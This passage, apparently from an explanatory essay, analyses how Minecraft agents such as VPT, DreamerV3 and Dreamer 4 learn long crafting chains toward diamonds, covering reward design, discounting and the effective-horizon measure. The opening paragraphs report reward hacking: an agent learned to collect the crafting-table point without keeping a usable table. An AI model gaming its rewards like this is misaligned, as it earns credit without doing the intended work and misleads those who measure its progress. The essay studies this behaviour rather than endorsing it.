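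The agent learned to collect the point for a crafting table in this way, which left it without a real table for making a wooden pickaxe. According to the researchers, this did not happen with the early-game model, perhaps because that model had a stronger habit of making tables properly. They also argue that an agent that often reaches the later items will give up the trick. The trick earns one point quickly but prevents the agent from getting the much larger rewards for stone and iron.

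This account conflicts with the original one. Dharna and colleagues say that the agent trained from the foundation model failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe. In 2022, Baker and colleagues reported that the agent mined iron ore, which takes a real stone pickaxe. The two papers share an author, Jeff Clune, so the story of the false table is probably true. It may come from an earlier run or describe only one stage of training. The 2022 account is better evidence of how far the agent got, because Baker and colleagues plotted how often it obtained each item.

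If the account is right about the false table, it is a small example of an agent treating a subgoal as an end. A false table doesn't help make a pickaxe, but the separate reward gave the agent a reason to get one. Rewarding only the final pickaxe would have removed that reason, but the agent would probably have learned nothing, since none of the starting models could make even an iron pickaxe.

### Success rates compared with people's

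Baker and colleagues compared the VPT pickaxe agent, which was trained from the early-game model, with contractors they had asked to make a diamond pickaxe from scratch.

| Item | VPT pickaxe agent | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | More than 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The contractors' sessions lasted 20 minutes, and the percentages probably count only what they had obtained after ten. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of the network's inner workings, gives nearly the same rates for the agent and calls its behaviour very consistent. (The models labelled VPT in the Dreamer 4 comparison by Hafner and colleagues made no wooden pickaxes at all, so they are almost certainly cloned models and not this agent.)

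The agent did better than the contractors until the last step, making the pickaxe. About four in five contractors who found a diamond went on to make one, compared with about one in eight of the times the agent found a diamond.

Some of this difference has ordinary causes. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, and the agent may often have found only one or two. It may also have run out of time, or been too far underground to get more wood for sticks. Contractors who find diamonds within ten minutes are presumably the best players, so we would expect them to finish quickly.

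The rewards may be another cause. At the final success rate, the diamond pickaxe contributes about 0.2 points to an average score of 25, or less than 1%. Earlier in training it must have contributed even less. The agent therefore had strong and frequent encouragement to make iron pickaxes but very little to make the diamond pickaxe the task was named after. If its skill at each step simply reflects how often training rewarded that step, its success rate should drop sharply at the end. A person told to make a diamond pickaxe has a reason to hurry back to a table as soon as they have three diamonds, even if they have never made the pickaxe before.

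### Whose subgoals were they?

The strongest reason to doubt that the agent worked out its own subgoals is that the researchers chose them when they designed the rewards. The agent never had to discover that getting diamonds requires iron, because it was also rewarded for getting iron. It learned most of its skills from human video. A policy that had learned to pursue the next rewarded item, without representing the diamond pickaxe at all, could earn nearly as much reward.

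The coal and torches offer a way to check this, because the researchers rewarded the agent for having them but not for using them. Baker and colleagues say the agent rarely placed torches or burned coal when smelting. Yet it must have collected them to earn the reward it did. The wood, stone and iron items are worth 20 points together, or at most about 19 on average when a fifth of the episodes end without an iron pickaxe. To average 25 without any coal or torches, the agent would have needed about ten diamonds in every episode where it found any. With that many, it would hardly have made so few diamond pickaxes.

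So the agent apparently spent time mining coal and making torches that it then left unused. This fits an agent whose behaviour follows the item rewards much better than one that collects things because they help it get a diamond pickaxe. This is an inference from average scores, and the researchers could test it directly by removing the rewards for coal and torches and retraining the agent.

Other behaviour is harder to explain as collecting one reward after another. The researchers report that the agent returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier, explored caves, dug in efficient patterns, and burned its wooden pickaxes as fuel once it had moved on to iron tools. None of these actions earned a reward of its own. Returning to a table takes time and is worthwhile only because of what the agent can make there. Burning a wooden pickaxe gets a second use out of an item the agent has already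 been rewarded for. The researchers had expected it to use coal or spare logs as fuel instead.

The agent may have learned these methods from human players rather than inventing them. Players in the videos return to their tables, and some probably burn old tools too. The early-game model had never made a wooden pickaxe in free play, so it had none to burn, but it could still have learned from the videos what people do with them. One could test how much reinforcement learning added by giving the early-game model a furnace, some iron ore and a wooden pickaxe, and counting how often it burned the pickaxe before any training with rewards.

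Even if the agent had never seen anyone burn a pickaxe, it could have learned to do so through training, without reasoning about it. Over 1.4 million episodes, it would sometimes have put a wooden pickaxe in the furnace by chance or by imperfect imitation. When the iron melted and rewards followed, training would have made that action more likely. The resulting habit helps the agent get a later item, but the sight of an open furnace and a pickaxe in the inventory could be enough to trigger it. The search for better methods would then have taken place across episodes, as the training program adjusted the network. Every episode had the same rules, rewards and empty starting inventory, so the finished agent never needed to work out a new method while playing.

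## Training with a world model: DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

The VPT pickaxe agent learned which actions earned points, but its training never required it to predict how an action would change the game. A world model is a network that predicts what the agent will observe after an action and how much reward it will get. An agent can use one to try out actions without taking them in the game, which seems closer to working out the steps to a goal. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 both found diamonds after training with world models. DreamerV3 used no recordings of human play, whereas Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings and never practised in the real game.

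### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 trains three networks together while the agent plays. The world model predicts what will happen, the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the actor is the policy. The world model has six parts. In the table, x is the observation, a is the action and t is the time step.

| Part | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁ and aₜ₋₁ | hₜ, a memory of what has happened so far |
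| Encoder | hₜ and xₜ | zₜ, a compressed code for the observation |
| Dynamics predictor | hₜ only | A guess at zₜ, made without the observation |
| Reward predictor | hₜ and zₜ | The reward |
| Continue predictor | hₜ and zₜ | Whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | hₜ and zₜ | A reconstruction of xₜ |

The dynamics predictor allows training to continue without the game. During real play, the encoder computes z from the screen. An imagined sequence has no screen, so the sequence model continues from the predictor's estimate of z instead.

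Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, train the world model to minimise a loss with three terms:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred is small when the model predicts rewards and episode endings correctly and reconstructs observations well. L_dyn and L_rep both measure the KL divergence between the encoder's code and the dynamics predictor's prediction of it. L_dyn trains the predictor to match the encoder, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. The encoder could make prediction trivial by leaving out most of what is on the screen. To prevent this, DreamerV3 gives L_rep a small weight and stops optimizing both terms once the divergence is low enough.

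The researchers removed parts of this training in tests on 14 varied tasks and found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing observations and much less on predicting rewards. So most of what the world model learns is about the game in general and could in principle be used to pursue other goals, but the actor learns to get one particular set of rewards.

The actor learns only from imagined sequences. The training program picks a moment from the agent's stored experience, and the actor and world model continue from there for 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of game time. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, the actor chooses again, and so on. Most rewards in Minecraft are much further away than that, so the critic has to estimate what would follow. Working backwards from the last imagined step, the program computes a return for each state:

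Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁], with R_T = v(s_T).

Here s is the state (h and z together), r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The discount factor γ is 0.997. The number λ, which is 0.95, sets how much weight the calculation gives to the imagined sequence relative to the critic's estimate at each step.

Suppose the agent is chopping a tree and gets a second log at the end of an imagined sequence. It earns no reward for this log, but the critic's estimate is 5 points for the final state and 4 for all the earlier ones, because in past play the agent usually earned more after collecting two logs. The return for the first state is about 4.3, higher than the critic's estimate of 4.

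As in VPT's reinforcement learning, training favours actions whose returns beat the critic's estimate and adds a small entropy bonus. The critic learns to predict those returns. Over many rounds, high values spread backwards from rewarding states to the states that usually lead to them. Training can therefore link collecting a second log to making a stone pickaxe much later, even if no single imagined sequence covers all the steps between them.

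### Imagination in training but not in play

At each step of play, DreamerV3's encoder and sequence model update z and h, the actor turns them into a probability for each action, and the program samples one action from those probabilities. Hafner and colleagues describe this as acting "without lookahead", because DreamerV3 doesn't use its world model to compare possible futures while it plays. Some other agents do use a learned model to plan before they act, including MuZero, an earlier program that learned board games and Atari games.

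The difference matters for whether an agent can pursue goals flexibly. If an iron pickaxe stopped working on diamond ore, an agent that searched could compare other tools in its world model, if the model predicted their effects correctly. DreamerV3 would do whatever its actor had learned to do in similar situations, and only more training would change that. The actor may still look ahead internally, since h and z contain the information from which the world model predicts the next moments, but finding diamonds does not show whether it does.

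The agent is also unlikely to form long plans in imagination during training, because each imagined sequence starts from a moment it has already reached and covers less than a second. The world model learns recipes from experience, so it probably cannot predict an iron ingot before the agent has smelted one. The agent presumably first obtained each item by chance in the real game, and training in imagination then made it better at obtaining that item again.

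### The diamond experiment

For the 2025 paper, the researchers trained ten copies of DreamerV3 for 100 million steps each. At normal speed, 100 million steps is about 58 days of play, although the paper reports about 100 days. Each copy trained on one GPU for nine days, with 64 games running at once, and training reused each step about 32 times. Episodes lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, and ended early if the agent died.

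In each episode, the agent earned one point the first time it obtained each of the twelve items in the MineRL table, from the log to the diamond. Hafner and colleagues explain in a 2024 version of the paper that the agent also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart it recovered.

The first version, from January 2023, describes the controls in more detail. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent 25 actions, chosen for the diamond task, which let it craft only some of the game's 379 recipes. They also made blocks break at 100 times the normal speed. These choices make discovering a recipe fairly easy. An agent that has the right ingredients, is next to a crafting table and picks among the 25 actions at random will find the right crafting command in 25 tries on average, or little more than a second.

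DreamerV3 also received more information than a person gets from looking at the screen. Besides a 64 by 64 pixel image, it received the number of each item it was carrying, the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath. It also received the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode, which the researchers included to show which milestones the agent had already reached. A policy could learn to respond to the most advanced item in this record by working on the next one, without representing the diamond at all.

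### What "sparse" and "from scratch" mean here

Hafner and colleagues call these rewards sparse because an episode has only twelve of them over thousands of steps, but they are still given for milestones that people chose. *Align-RUDDER* used a sparser reward, given only for the diamond.

"From scratch" means that the networks started with random weights and the agent had no recordings of human play. But the researchers still built knowledge of the game into the list of rewarded items and the choice of crafting commands.

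Unlike the VPT agent, DreamerV3 had to learn for itself how many of each item it needed, because logs after the first earned no reward. A crafting table and a wooden pickaxe together take nine planks, which require three logs. Hafner and colleagues report that the agent learned to collect several of an item when a later one required it, and that it made fewer surplus items as training went on.

DreamerV3's second and third logs earned no reward and were useful only for what it could make from them. The VPT agent, by contrast, apparently collected coal and torches for reward and rarely used them. DreamerV3's extra logs are good evidence that training taught it to prepare for later items, but weaker evidence that it chooses its preparations by thinking about those items. The critic's values could also have produced a simple habit of chopping until the inventory shows three logs.

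### Every agent found a diamond, but few episodes did

In the 2023 experiment, 24 of 40 training runs produced at least one diamond. The agents found diamonds in 50 episodes, and the most successful agent did so in six. The first diamond came after about 29 million steps. Each run lasted 100 million steps, or at least 2,778 episodes, so fewer than one in 2,000 episodes produced a diamond.

In the later experiment, all ten agents found a diamond at least once. If each had still had the earlier 60% chance, this would have happened only about 0.6% of the time, so the method had almost certainly improved. The researchers had changed the network, kept more past experience and doubled the amount of training on each step of play.

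Nevertheless, the fact that every agent found a diamond is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that finds a diamond in one of every thousand episodes has a 94% chance of finding at least one over 2,778 episodes. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 was obtaining diamonds in 0.4% of episodes by the end of training. At that rate, it needs an average of 250 episodes to find a diamond, which could take up to 125 hours of play.

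Scientific American (2025) reports Hafner's estimate that Dreamer needs about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert. The nine days are probably the running time of the experiment, which ran 64 games in parallel.

Because DreamerV3 so rarely reached its nominal goal, a diamond, nearly all the reward it trained on came from items along the way, as was true of the VPT agent and its diamond pickaxe. The finished agent averaged 9.1 points per episode, or roughly nine of the twelve items, and diamonds contributed about 0.004 of those points.

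### Other algorithms and an earlier curriculum

The researchers gave three established algorithms the same task and the same number of steps. None of the three learns a world model.

| Algorithm | Average score after 100 million steps | Found a diamond in training |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | All runs |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | No runs |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | No runs |
| PPO | 5.1 | No runs |

Some of these agents got as far as an iron pickaxe. The researchers tuned settings for them but ran DreamerV3 with its defaults, which makes its result more impressive. But DreamerV3 did much more computation per step of play. Hafner and colleagues say their PPO program runs about ten times faster because it reuses less experience. The comparison therefore shows that DreamerV3 learns more from a limited amount of play, but not how well the others would have done with ten times as many steps.

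DreamerV3's claim to be the first to find diamonds from scratch also excludes agents trained with a curriculum, a plan for which tasks an agent practises and when. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) had used a curriculum that changed as the agent learned in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*. Hafner and colleagues borrowed faster block breaking from that work but kept the task the same throughout.

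However, a list of twelve rewards can partly serve as a curriculum, because the researchers chose items that depend on one another. At the start, only logs are within easy reach, so the agent practises getting them. Once it can do that, it can learn to make planks, and so on up the technology tree, without anyone scheduling the lessons.

### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 without any practice games because they had robots in mind, which can be dangerous to themselves and others while only partly trained. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of the VPT contractors' play, including their recorded actions. It used the native interface and received images of 640 by 360 pixels, much sharper than those given to earlier agents, but no separate inventory data.

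The Dreamer 4 paper says the agent used a hundredth as much data as VPT, but that figure counts all the online video the VPT project found. The VPT policy trained on only about 70,000 hours of that video, so Dreamer 4 used closer to 1/28 as much training data.

Training had three phases, the first of which produced a world model with two billion parameters. One part of the model compresses each frame of video, and another predicts the next compressed frame from the past frames and actions, starting with random noise and cleaning it up in four steps. Most of the learning requires only video. A model that saw all the recordings, but had the actions for just 100 hours of them, gained at least 85% of the benefit of having every action. Some of this benefit carried over to regions of the game for which the model had no actions.

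To check the world model, the researchers asked a person to play inside it as if it were the game. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. But the new model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes blur or turn into other items.

In the second phase, the network learned to predict the players' actions for each of 20 short tasks, such as mining a log or placing a crafting table. This is behavioural cloning with the task as an extra input. The network also learned to predict a reward when a player completed the task. The researchers kept the task input from affecting the predicted video, since the world model might otherwise learn to predict a diamond simply because the agent was looking for one.

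The third phase was imagination training. Starting from moments in the recordings, the policy acted inside the world model and the reward predictor scored the results. The training program then sorted the imagined steps into those that did at least as well as the value estimate (D⁺) and those that did worse (D⁻), and minimised

L = (0.5/|D⁻|) Σ log π(a | s) − (0.5/|D⁺|) Σ log π(a | s) + (0.3/N) Σ KL(π, π_clone).

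The first sum runs over D⁻ and makes the worse actions less likely, while the second runs over D⁺ and makes the better ones more likely, regardless of how much worse or better they were. The third sum runs over all N steps.

The last term is a KL penalty with the two policies in the opposite order from VPT's. It grows when the agent does something the cloned policy would rarely do. The researchers wanted to keep the policy's behaviour reasonable, and the penalty probably also keeps the agent in situations like those in the recordings, where the world model's predictions are most reliable.

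### A list of instructions leading to diamonds

The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in new worlds for 60 minutes, starting with an empty inventory. They gave it a fixed sequence of 25 prompts, each specifying a task and how many times to do it, rather than just the task of mining a diamond.

| Stage | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | Mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, craft and place a table, craft 4 sticks, craft and use the pickaxe |
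| Stone pickaxe | Mine 3 cobblestones, craft 4 planks, craft and place a table, craft 4 sticks, craft and use the pickaxe |
| Iron pickaxe | Mine 3 iron ore and 8 cobblestones, craft 4 planks, craft and place a table, craft a furnace, 3 iron ingots and 2 sticks, craft and use the pickaxe |
| Diamond | Mine diamonds until the episode ends |

The Dreamer 4 paper compares Dreamer 4 with several agents trained only by cloning. One started from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images. Another was Dreamer 4 before imagination training. The percentages below come from 1,000 episodes per agent. Agents labeled "prompted" received the sequence above.

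| Agent | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT early-game model | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloned from scratch, no task | 63.8% | 33.8% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloned from scratch, prompted | 93.5% | 86.5% | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cloned from Gemma 3, prompted | 97.2% | 94.1% | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Cloned from world model, no task | 90.6% | 77.3% | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
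| Cloned from world model, prompted | 99.1% | 97.3% | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, prompted | 98.5% | 96.6% | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven episodes, and the same agent before imagination training found none. If the two were equally good, chance would split seven diamonds this unevenly about once in 64 comparisons. So imagination training probably helped, although Dreamer 4's true rate of finding diamonds could easily be half or twice the measured one. Imagination training also made the agent faster. Its successful attempts to make an iron pickaxe took an average of 13.3 minutes, compared with 17.0 for the cloned agent.

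VPT's results look worse here than in the original study. Only 4.7% of hour-long episodes produced a crafting table, so those episodes would have to average about ten tables each to match the earlier estimate of about 0.48 an hour. This could happen if the model sometimes got stuck making tables, but the two evaluations may also have differed in some way that lowered VPT's results.

The agent cloned from scratch without a task made a crafting table in most of its episodes, which suggests that the lack of a stated task was not the main reason the VPT foundation model made so few. However, the new agent saw the game at higher resolution and learned only from stretches of play in which someone completed one of the 20 tasks, so its data contained less aimless play.

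### What the instructions contribute

Up to the iron pickaxe, the task input improved results more than imagination training did. Among the agents cloned from the world model, adding the task input raised the success rate for stone pickaxes from 38.4% to 89.4%, and for iron pickaxes from 0.1% to 16.9%. Imagination training then raised the iron pickaxe rate to 29.0% and hardly changed the stone pickaxe rate.

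The task input could help in two ways. During training, it lets the network learn separately what players do when pursuing different goals. During the test, it gives the agent the order of the steps. The comparison does not separate these effects, but researchers could do so by giving a trained agent the same prompts in a random order, or by moving to the next prompt after a fixed time whether or not the agent had finished.

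Either way, Dreamer 4 didn't have to work out that diamonds require iron or that iron requires stone, because the prompts already reflected this. It also received an instruction to make a new crafting table for each pickaxe, whereas the VPT agent had to learn to keep its table or return to it. The prompts also make up for the network's short memory by indicating which stage the agent has reached. Without them, an agent that remembers 9.6 seconds and has no inventory reading could easily lose track.

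Dreamer 4's success at the whole chain is weak evidence of flexible subgoal pursuit, because the complete system resembles a hand-written script that calls on learned skills. If the agent started with an iron pickaxe, its scripted instructions would still include collecting ten logs. An agent that recognised the shortcut could show this only by ignoring its instructions.

The agent does have to fill in some steps itself. The sequence has no prompt for placing the furnace, for instance, so an agent told to make iron ingots must put the furnace down, open it, add ore and fuel, and wait. It must also find its own way to iron and diamonds. But the recordings show people doing all of these things. An agent given no task made a stone pickaxe in more than a third of its episodes, so imitation alone can produce the early part of the chain.

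Hafner and colleagues list automatically discovering goals that break up long tasks as a direction for future research. A simple test of progress would be to give the agent the diamond prompt from the first step and see whether it goes to a tree. None of the agents in their comparison were run this way. The present version would probably fail because its training sequences are only about 13 seconds long. Those for the diamond task presumably show players who already have an iron pickaxe and are close to the ore, so the agent would have had little chance to learn that the same task can begin with chopping wood.

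## How long the tasks are: action counts and effective horizon

The main figure given for the length of the diamond pickaxe task is 24,000 actions, or 20 minutes of play. Many of those actions involve no real choice, so the task requires fewer than 24,000 decisions. An agent can also learn to complete a task this long while looking less than a minute ahead.

### What the 24,000 actions consist of

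The figure of 24,000 actions is a lower limit, because fewer than half of Baker and colleagues' contractors made a diamond pickaxe within their 20 minutes. But the VPT pickaxe agent had only 12,000 actions per episode, so when it succeeded, it used at most half that number.

Chopping one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, but a person makes a single decision to hold down the button until the block breaks. The five logs the task requires therefore take 300 actions and very few decisions. If people pause as often in this task as in their other play (35% of frames), about 8,400 of the 24,000 actions are empty.

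The action count also depends on the interface. An agent that acted five times a second would need 6,000 actions for the same 20 minutes of play. DreamerV3's version of the game made blocks break so quickly that a log probably took a single action, so its action counts are not comparable with VPT's.

How hard it is to take 60 correct actions in a row depends on how likely the policy is to choose the correct action at each step. A policy that attacks with probability 0.5 at each step almost never gets the log. At 0.9, it succeeds about once in 550 attempts, and at 0.99, it succeeds more than half the time.

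Counting milestones avoids this problem, but milestones are very unevenly spaced. The contractors' median was 970 actions for a crafting table, 1,390 for wooden tools and 2,790 for stone tools, whereas going from an iron pickaxe to a diamond often took more than 10,000. The player spends that last stretch reaching the right depth, digging and staying alive, so it doesn't contain more subgoals than the earlier ones. The first two or three minutes of play are therefore more useful than the next ten for testing whether an agent chooses its subgoals.

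### How discounting shortens the view

With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γᵏ of its value. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers often use as a nominal horizon. Hafner and colleagues list it among DreamerV3's settings as the "discount horizon".

| | VPT pickaxe agent | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Nominal horizon | 1,000 steps (50 seconds) | 333 steps (17 seconds) |
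| Distance at which a reward loses half its value | 693 steps | 231 steps |
| Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Weight of a reward 10,000 steps away | 0.00005 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Rewards beyond the nominal horizon still count, but those far beyond it count very little. The VPT agent earns 8/3 points for a diamond, but when the diamond is 10,000 actions away, discounting reduces that reward to about 0.0001 points. A single log earns only 1/8 of a point, yet getting one now is worth more than getting a diamond three minutes from now.

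The VPT agent nevertheless learned to find diamonds. A diamond 500 actions away is worth about 1.6 points, so training could strongly reinforce the last half-minute of a successful search. For much of the earlier digging, the agent probably relied on habits it had copied from people, which the KL penalty protected.

Discounting can also decide whether a preparation is worthwhile, such as picking up the crafting table before digging for cobblestone. Suppose that picking up the table takes four seconds, that all the rewarded cobblestone would otherwise arrive in ten seconds, and that a stone pickaxe is 1,400 actions away, which is the difference between the contractors' medians for wooden and stone tools. With VPT's discount factor, the delay costs about 0.06 points and the stone pickaxe is worth about 0.25, so the agent should take the table. With DreamerV3's factor, the delay would cost about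 0.12 points and the stone pickaxe would be worth only 0.015. An agent with the same rewards and timings would then do better to leave the table behind. (In DreamerV3's own game the blocks break faster, so the pickaxe would be closer.)

### How a short view can produce a long chain

Milestone rewards let an agent complete a chain far longer than its discount horizon. Suppose twelve items earn one point each and are 500 actions apart, and the discount factor is DreamerV3's 0.997. At the start, the first item is worth 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.22 points. All twelve together are worth about 0.29 points, so the first accounts for 78% of the total and the first two for 95%. The twelfth item, the diamond, contributes about 0.000000015 points.

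An agent trained this way chops wood because wood and planks soon earn points. The eventual diamond gives it almost no incentive to do so. Once it has planks, the next item is close enough to influence what it does, and so on for 6,000 actions. Because the rewarded items lead to a diamond, pursuing each short-term reward prepares the agent to get the next one.

DreamerV3's critic doesn't change this, because the future reward it estimates is also discounted. The extra logs that DreamerV3 learned to collect don't require looking far ahead either. They are useful as soon as the agent makes a table or a wooden pickaxe, so an agent that looks one or two items ahead would collect them too.

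A short discount horizon limits what the rewards encourage, but it doesn't limit what a network can represent. This matters more for VPT than for DreamerV3, because the people in VPT's training videos often had distant goals, and a policy that imitates them could have picked up some of their foresight before it received any reward. DreamerV3 had no recordings to learn from, so any foresight it has must come from the rewards or from predicting the game.

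### The effective horizon

A measure of difficulty should account for both the rewards and the habits an agent starts with. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes one for deterministic games, in which the same actions always have the same results. The measure is based on a simple learning algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy).

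GORP chooses the actions of an episode one at a time, with the help of a reference policy that stays fixed. Let T be the number of actions in an episode and A the number of actions available at each step. To choose the next action, GORP does the following:

1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions, of which there are Aᵏ.
2. It plays m episodes for each sequence. In each one it repeats the actions it has already chosen, takes the k actions it is testing, and lets the reference policy play to the end.
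3. It averages the rewards for each sequence and keeps the first action of the best one.

Doing this for all T actions takes T²Aᵏm steps of play, which is the same as T² multiplied by A to the power of k + log_A m. The effective horizon H is the smallest value that this exponent can take:

H = min over k of H_k, where H_k = k + log_A m_k.

Here m_k is the smallest number of trials per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best possible policy. If no number is enough, H_k is infinite. Each increase of one in the effective horizon multiplies the practice needed by A. In the worst possible game, where a learner may have to try half of all sequences, the exponent is the full T.

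The definition of effective horizon includes a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use one that picks every action with equal probability unless they specify another. The same game with the same rewards can therefore have a long effective horizon under one reference policy and a short one under another.

Three of their examples show how the measure differs from a count of actions. If only one sequence of T actions earns any points, the effective horizon is about T. If every correct action earns a point immediately, the effective horizon is small and barely grows with T. It stays small even if the points all arrive at the end of the episode, because GORP plays each trial to the end and uses the total score. A long delay alone does not make a task hard by this measure, whereas heavy discounting greatly reduces the value of any reward that comes after a long delay.

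### Evidence from other games

To calculate exact values, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state of 155 small environments. These were 67 shortened Atari games, 55 levels from a set of generated games called Procgen, and 33 grid mazes. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 actions. They then trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, in each environment for five million steps.

In 104 of the 155 environments, the best action at every step was the one that gave the highest average reward when all later actions were random. PPO found the best policy in 80 of these environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Estimates of the required training steps, calculated from the effective horizon, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. The correlation between PPO's and DQN's step counts was 0.77, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's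 step count about as well as the other algorithm's step count did.

The measure was less successful at predicting the effect of changing the rewards, which is closer to the question about milestones. In 77 versions of the grid mazes with extra rewards along the way, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in the amount of practice needed was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed window, did better for DQN, at 0.70. Laidlaw and colleagues also started PPO from a pre-trained policy in 82 environments and used that policy as the reference. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how much this helped, and that most other measures could not account for a change of starting policy.

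GORP is relevant to the dispute about goals because in a deterministic game it learns only a fixed list of actions. On full-length, deterministic versions of seven Atari games, it beat both PPO and DQN in two and at least one of them in three more. An agent can therefore get high scores in such games without representing a goal.

A fixed list would fail in Minecraft, because each episode takes place in a new world. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the measure to games with random events. They begin with the average reward that follows each action when all later play is random. They then improve these values k − 1 times, each time assuming the best next action instead of a random one. If always taking the highest-valued action is then the best policy, they define

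H̄_k = k + log_A(1/Δ_k²),

and otherwise H̄_k is infinite. The gap Δ_k is the smallest difference between the best and second-best action in any state, on a scale where an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1. A smaller gap requires more trials to detect. As before, the effective horizon is the smallest value over all k.

They tested the idea with a new algorithm, SQIRL, which explores at random and uses a neural network to estimate these values. They used the same 155 environments, but gave each action a 25% chance of being replaced by a repeat of the previous one. PPO solved 96 of them, DQN 76 and SQIRL 69. GORP, with its fixed lists, solved 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

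This is good evidence that looking no more than a few steps ahead is enough for many of the tasks that reinforcement learning solves. But the researchers had to tune SQIRL separately for each environment, and an occasional repeated action adds much less randomness than a new Minecraft landscape.

### An invented crafting chain

Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of a game's states, which is infeasible for full Minecraft. The following chain is therefore an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for the real game.

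An agent must give six commands in the right order to go from a log to a block of stone. It has ten commands to choose from at each step, and any wrong one ends the episode. One version of the game pays a point only for the stone. A random policy that has just given the correct first command will complete the other five once in 100,000 attempts. GORP needs only one success to identify the correct command, since the wrong ones never succeed. To have an even chance of getting the whole chain right, it needs about 69,000 trials per command, and the effective horizon is 1 + log₁₀ 69,000, or about 5.8. (Looking further ahead than one command doesn't lower this.)

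Now suppose the reference policy learned by imitating people and gives the correct command half the time. After a correct first command, it completes the chain once in 32 attempts. GORP then needs 30 trials per command, and the effective horizon falls to about 2.5.

| Reference policy | Rewarded items | Trials per command | Effective horizon | Episodes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Stone only | About 69,000 | 5.8 | 4.2 million |
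| Imitation-trained | Stone only | 30 | 2.5 | 1,800 |
| Random | Every item | 1 | 1 | 60 |

When every item earns a reward, one trial is enough, because the correct command always earns a point immediately and the wrong ones earn nothing. The chain has six steps in all three rows.

If each command in the same example requires holding a key for 60 steps, as chopping does, the episode lasts 360 actions. With a reward only for stone, the effective horizon rises to almost 360 for a random policy that may release the key at any moment. For an imitation-trained policy that always keeps holding a key once pressed, the effective horizon rises only from 2.5 to about 3.1.

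VPT's training runs fit this pattern. With rewards for the same items, the agent that started from a random network never reliably collected logs, while agents that started from cloned models got much further. DreamerV3 could start from random networks because its easier controls let it collect the first items through random play.

The comparison doesn't account for forgetting. GORP uses the same reference policy in every trial, so it still has a skill such as smelting when it reaches the furnace. Ordinary reinforcement learning explores with the policy it is changing, so it can lose the skill before then. VPT's KL penalty made its training a little more like GORP's by keeping the agent close to a fixed policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also acknowledge that the original measure ignores generalization, which is applying what works in one state to similar states. An agent that has learned to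 chop one tree doesn't have to learn to chop each new one separately, so the measure could make Minecraft look harder than it is.

### Predicting how many steps remain

An agent can also learn to estimate its own distance from a goal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, built this into Minecraft agents that receive a goal, such as collecting logs or hunting sheep. Their training data included successful episodes played by VPT. For each moment t in a recording that reaches its goal at time T, they defined the horizon as

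h = T − t,

the number of steps remaining. One part of the network learns to predict h from the current view and the goal. Another part, the policy, learns to predict the recorded action when it is given h as well. The researchers train both by minimising

L = −log π(a | h, f) − log μ(h | f),

where f is the network's summary of the situation and the goal, π is the policy and μ is the predictor.

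During play nobody knows how many steps remain, so the policy uses the predictor's estimate minus a constant c, with a minimum of zero. If the estimate is 200 steps and c is 50, the policy acts as the recorded players did 150 steps before success. The researchers think subtracting c encourages the agent to finish sooner. They report that using the predicted horizon raised the average success rate by 27% when one policy handled several tasks.

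Like the effective horizon, this distance depends on the policy. A network trained on a slow player's recordings would predict a greater distance to the same tree. The estimate is also uncertain because the agent sees little of the world. For example, the nearest sheep may be just behind a hill.

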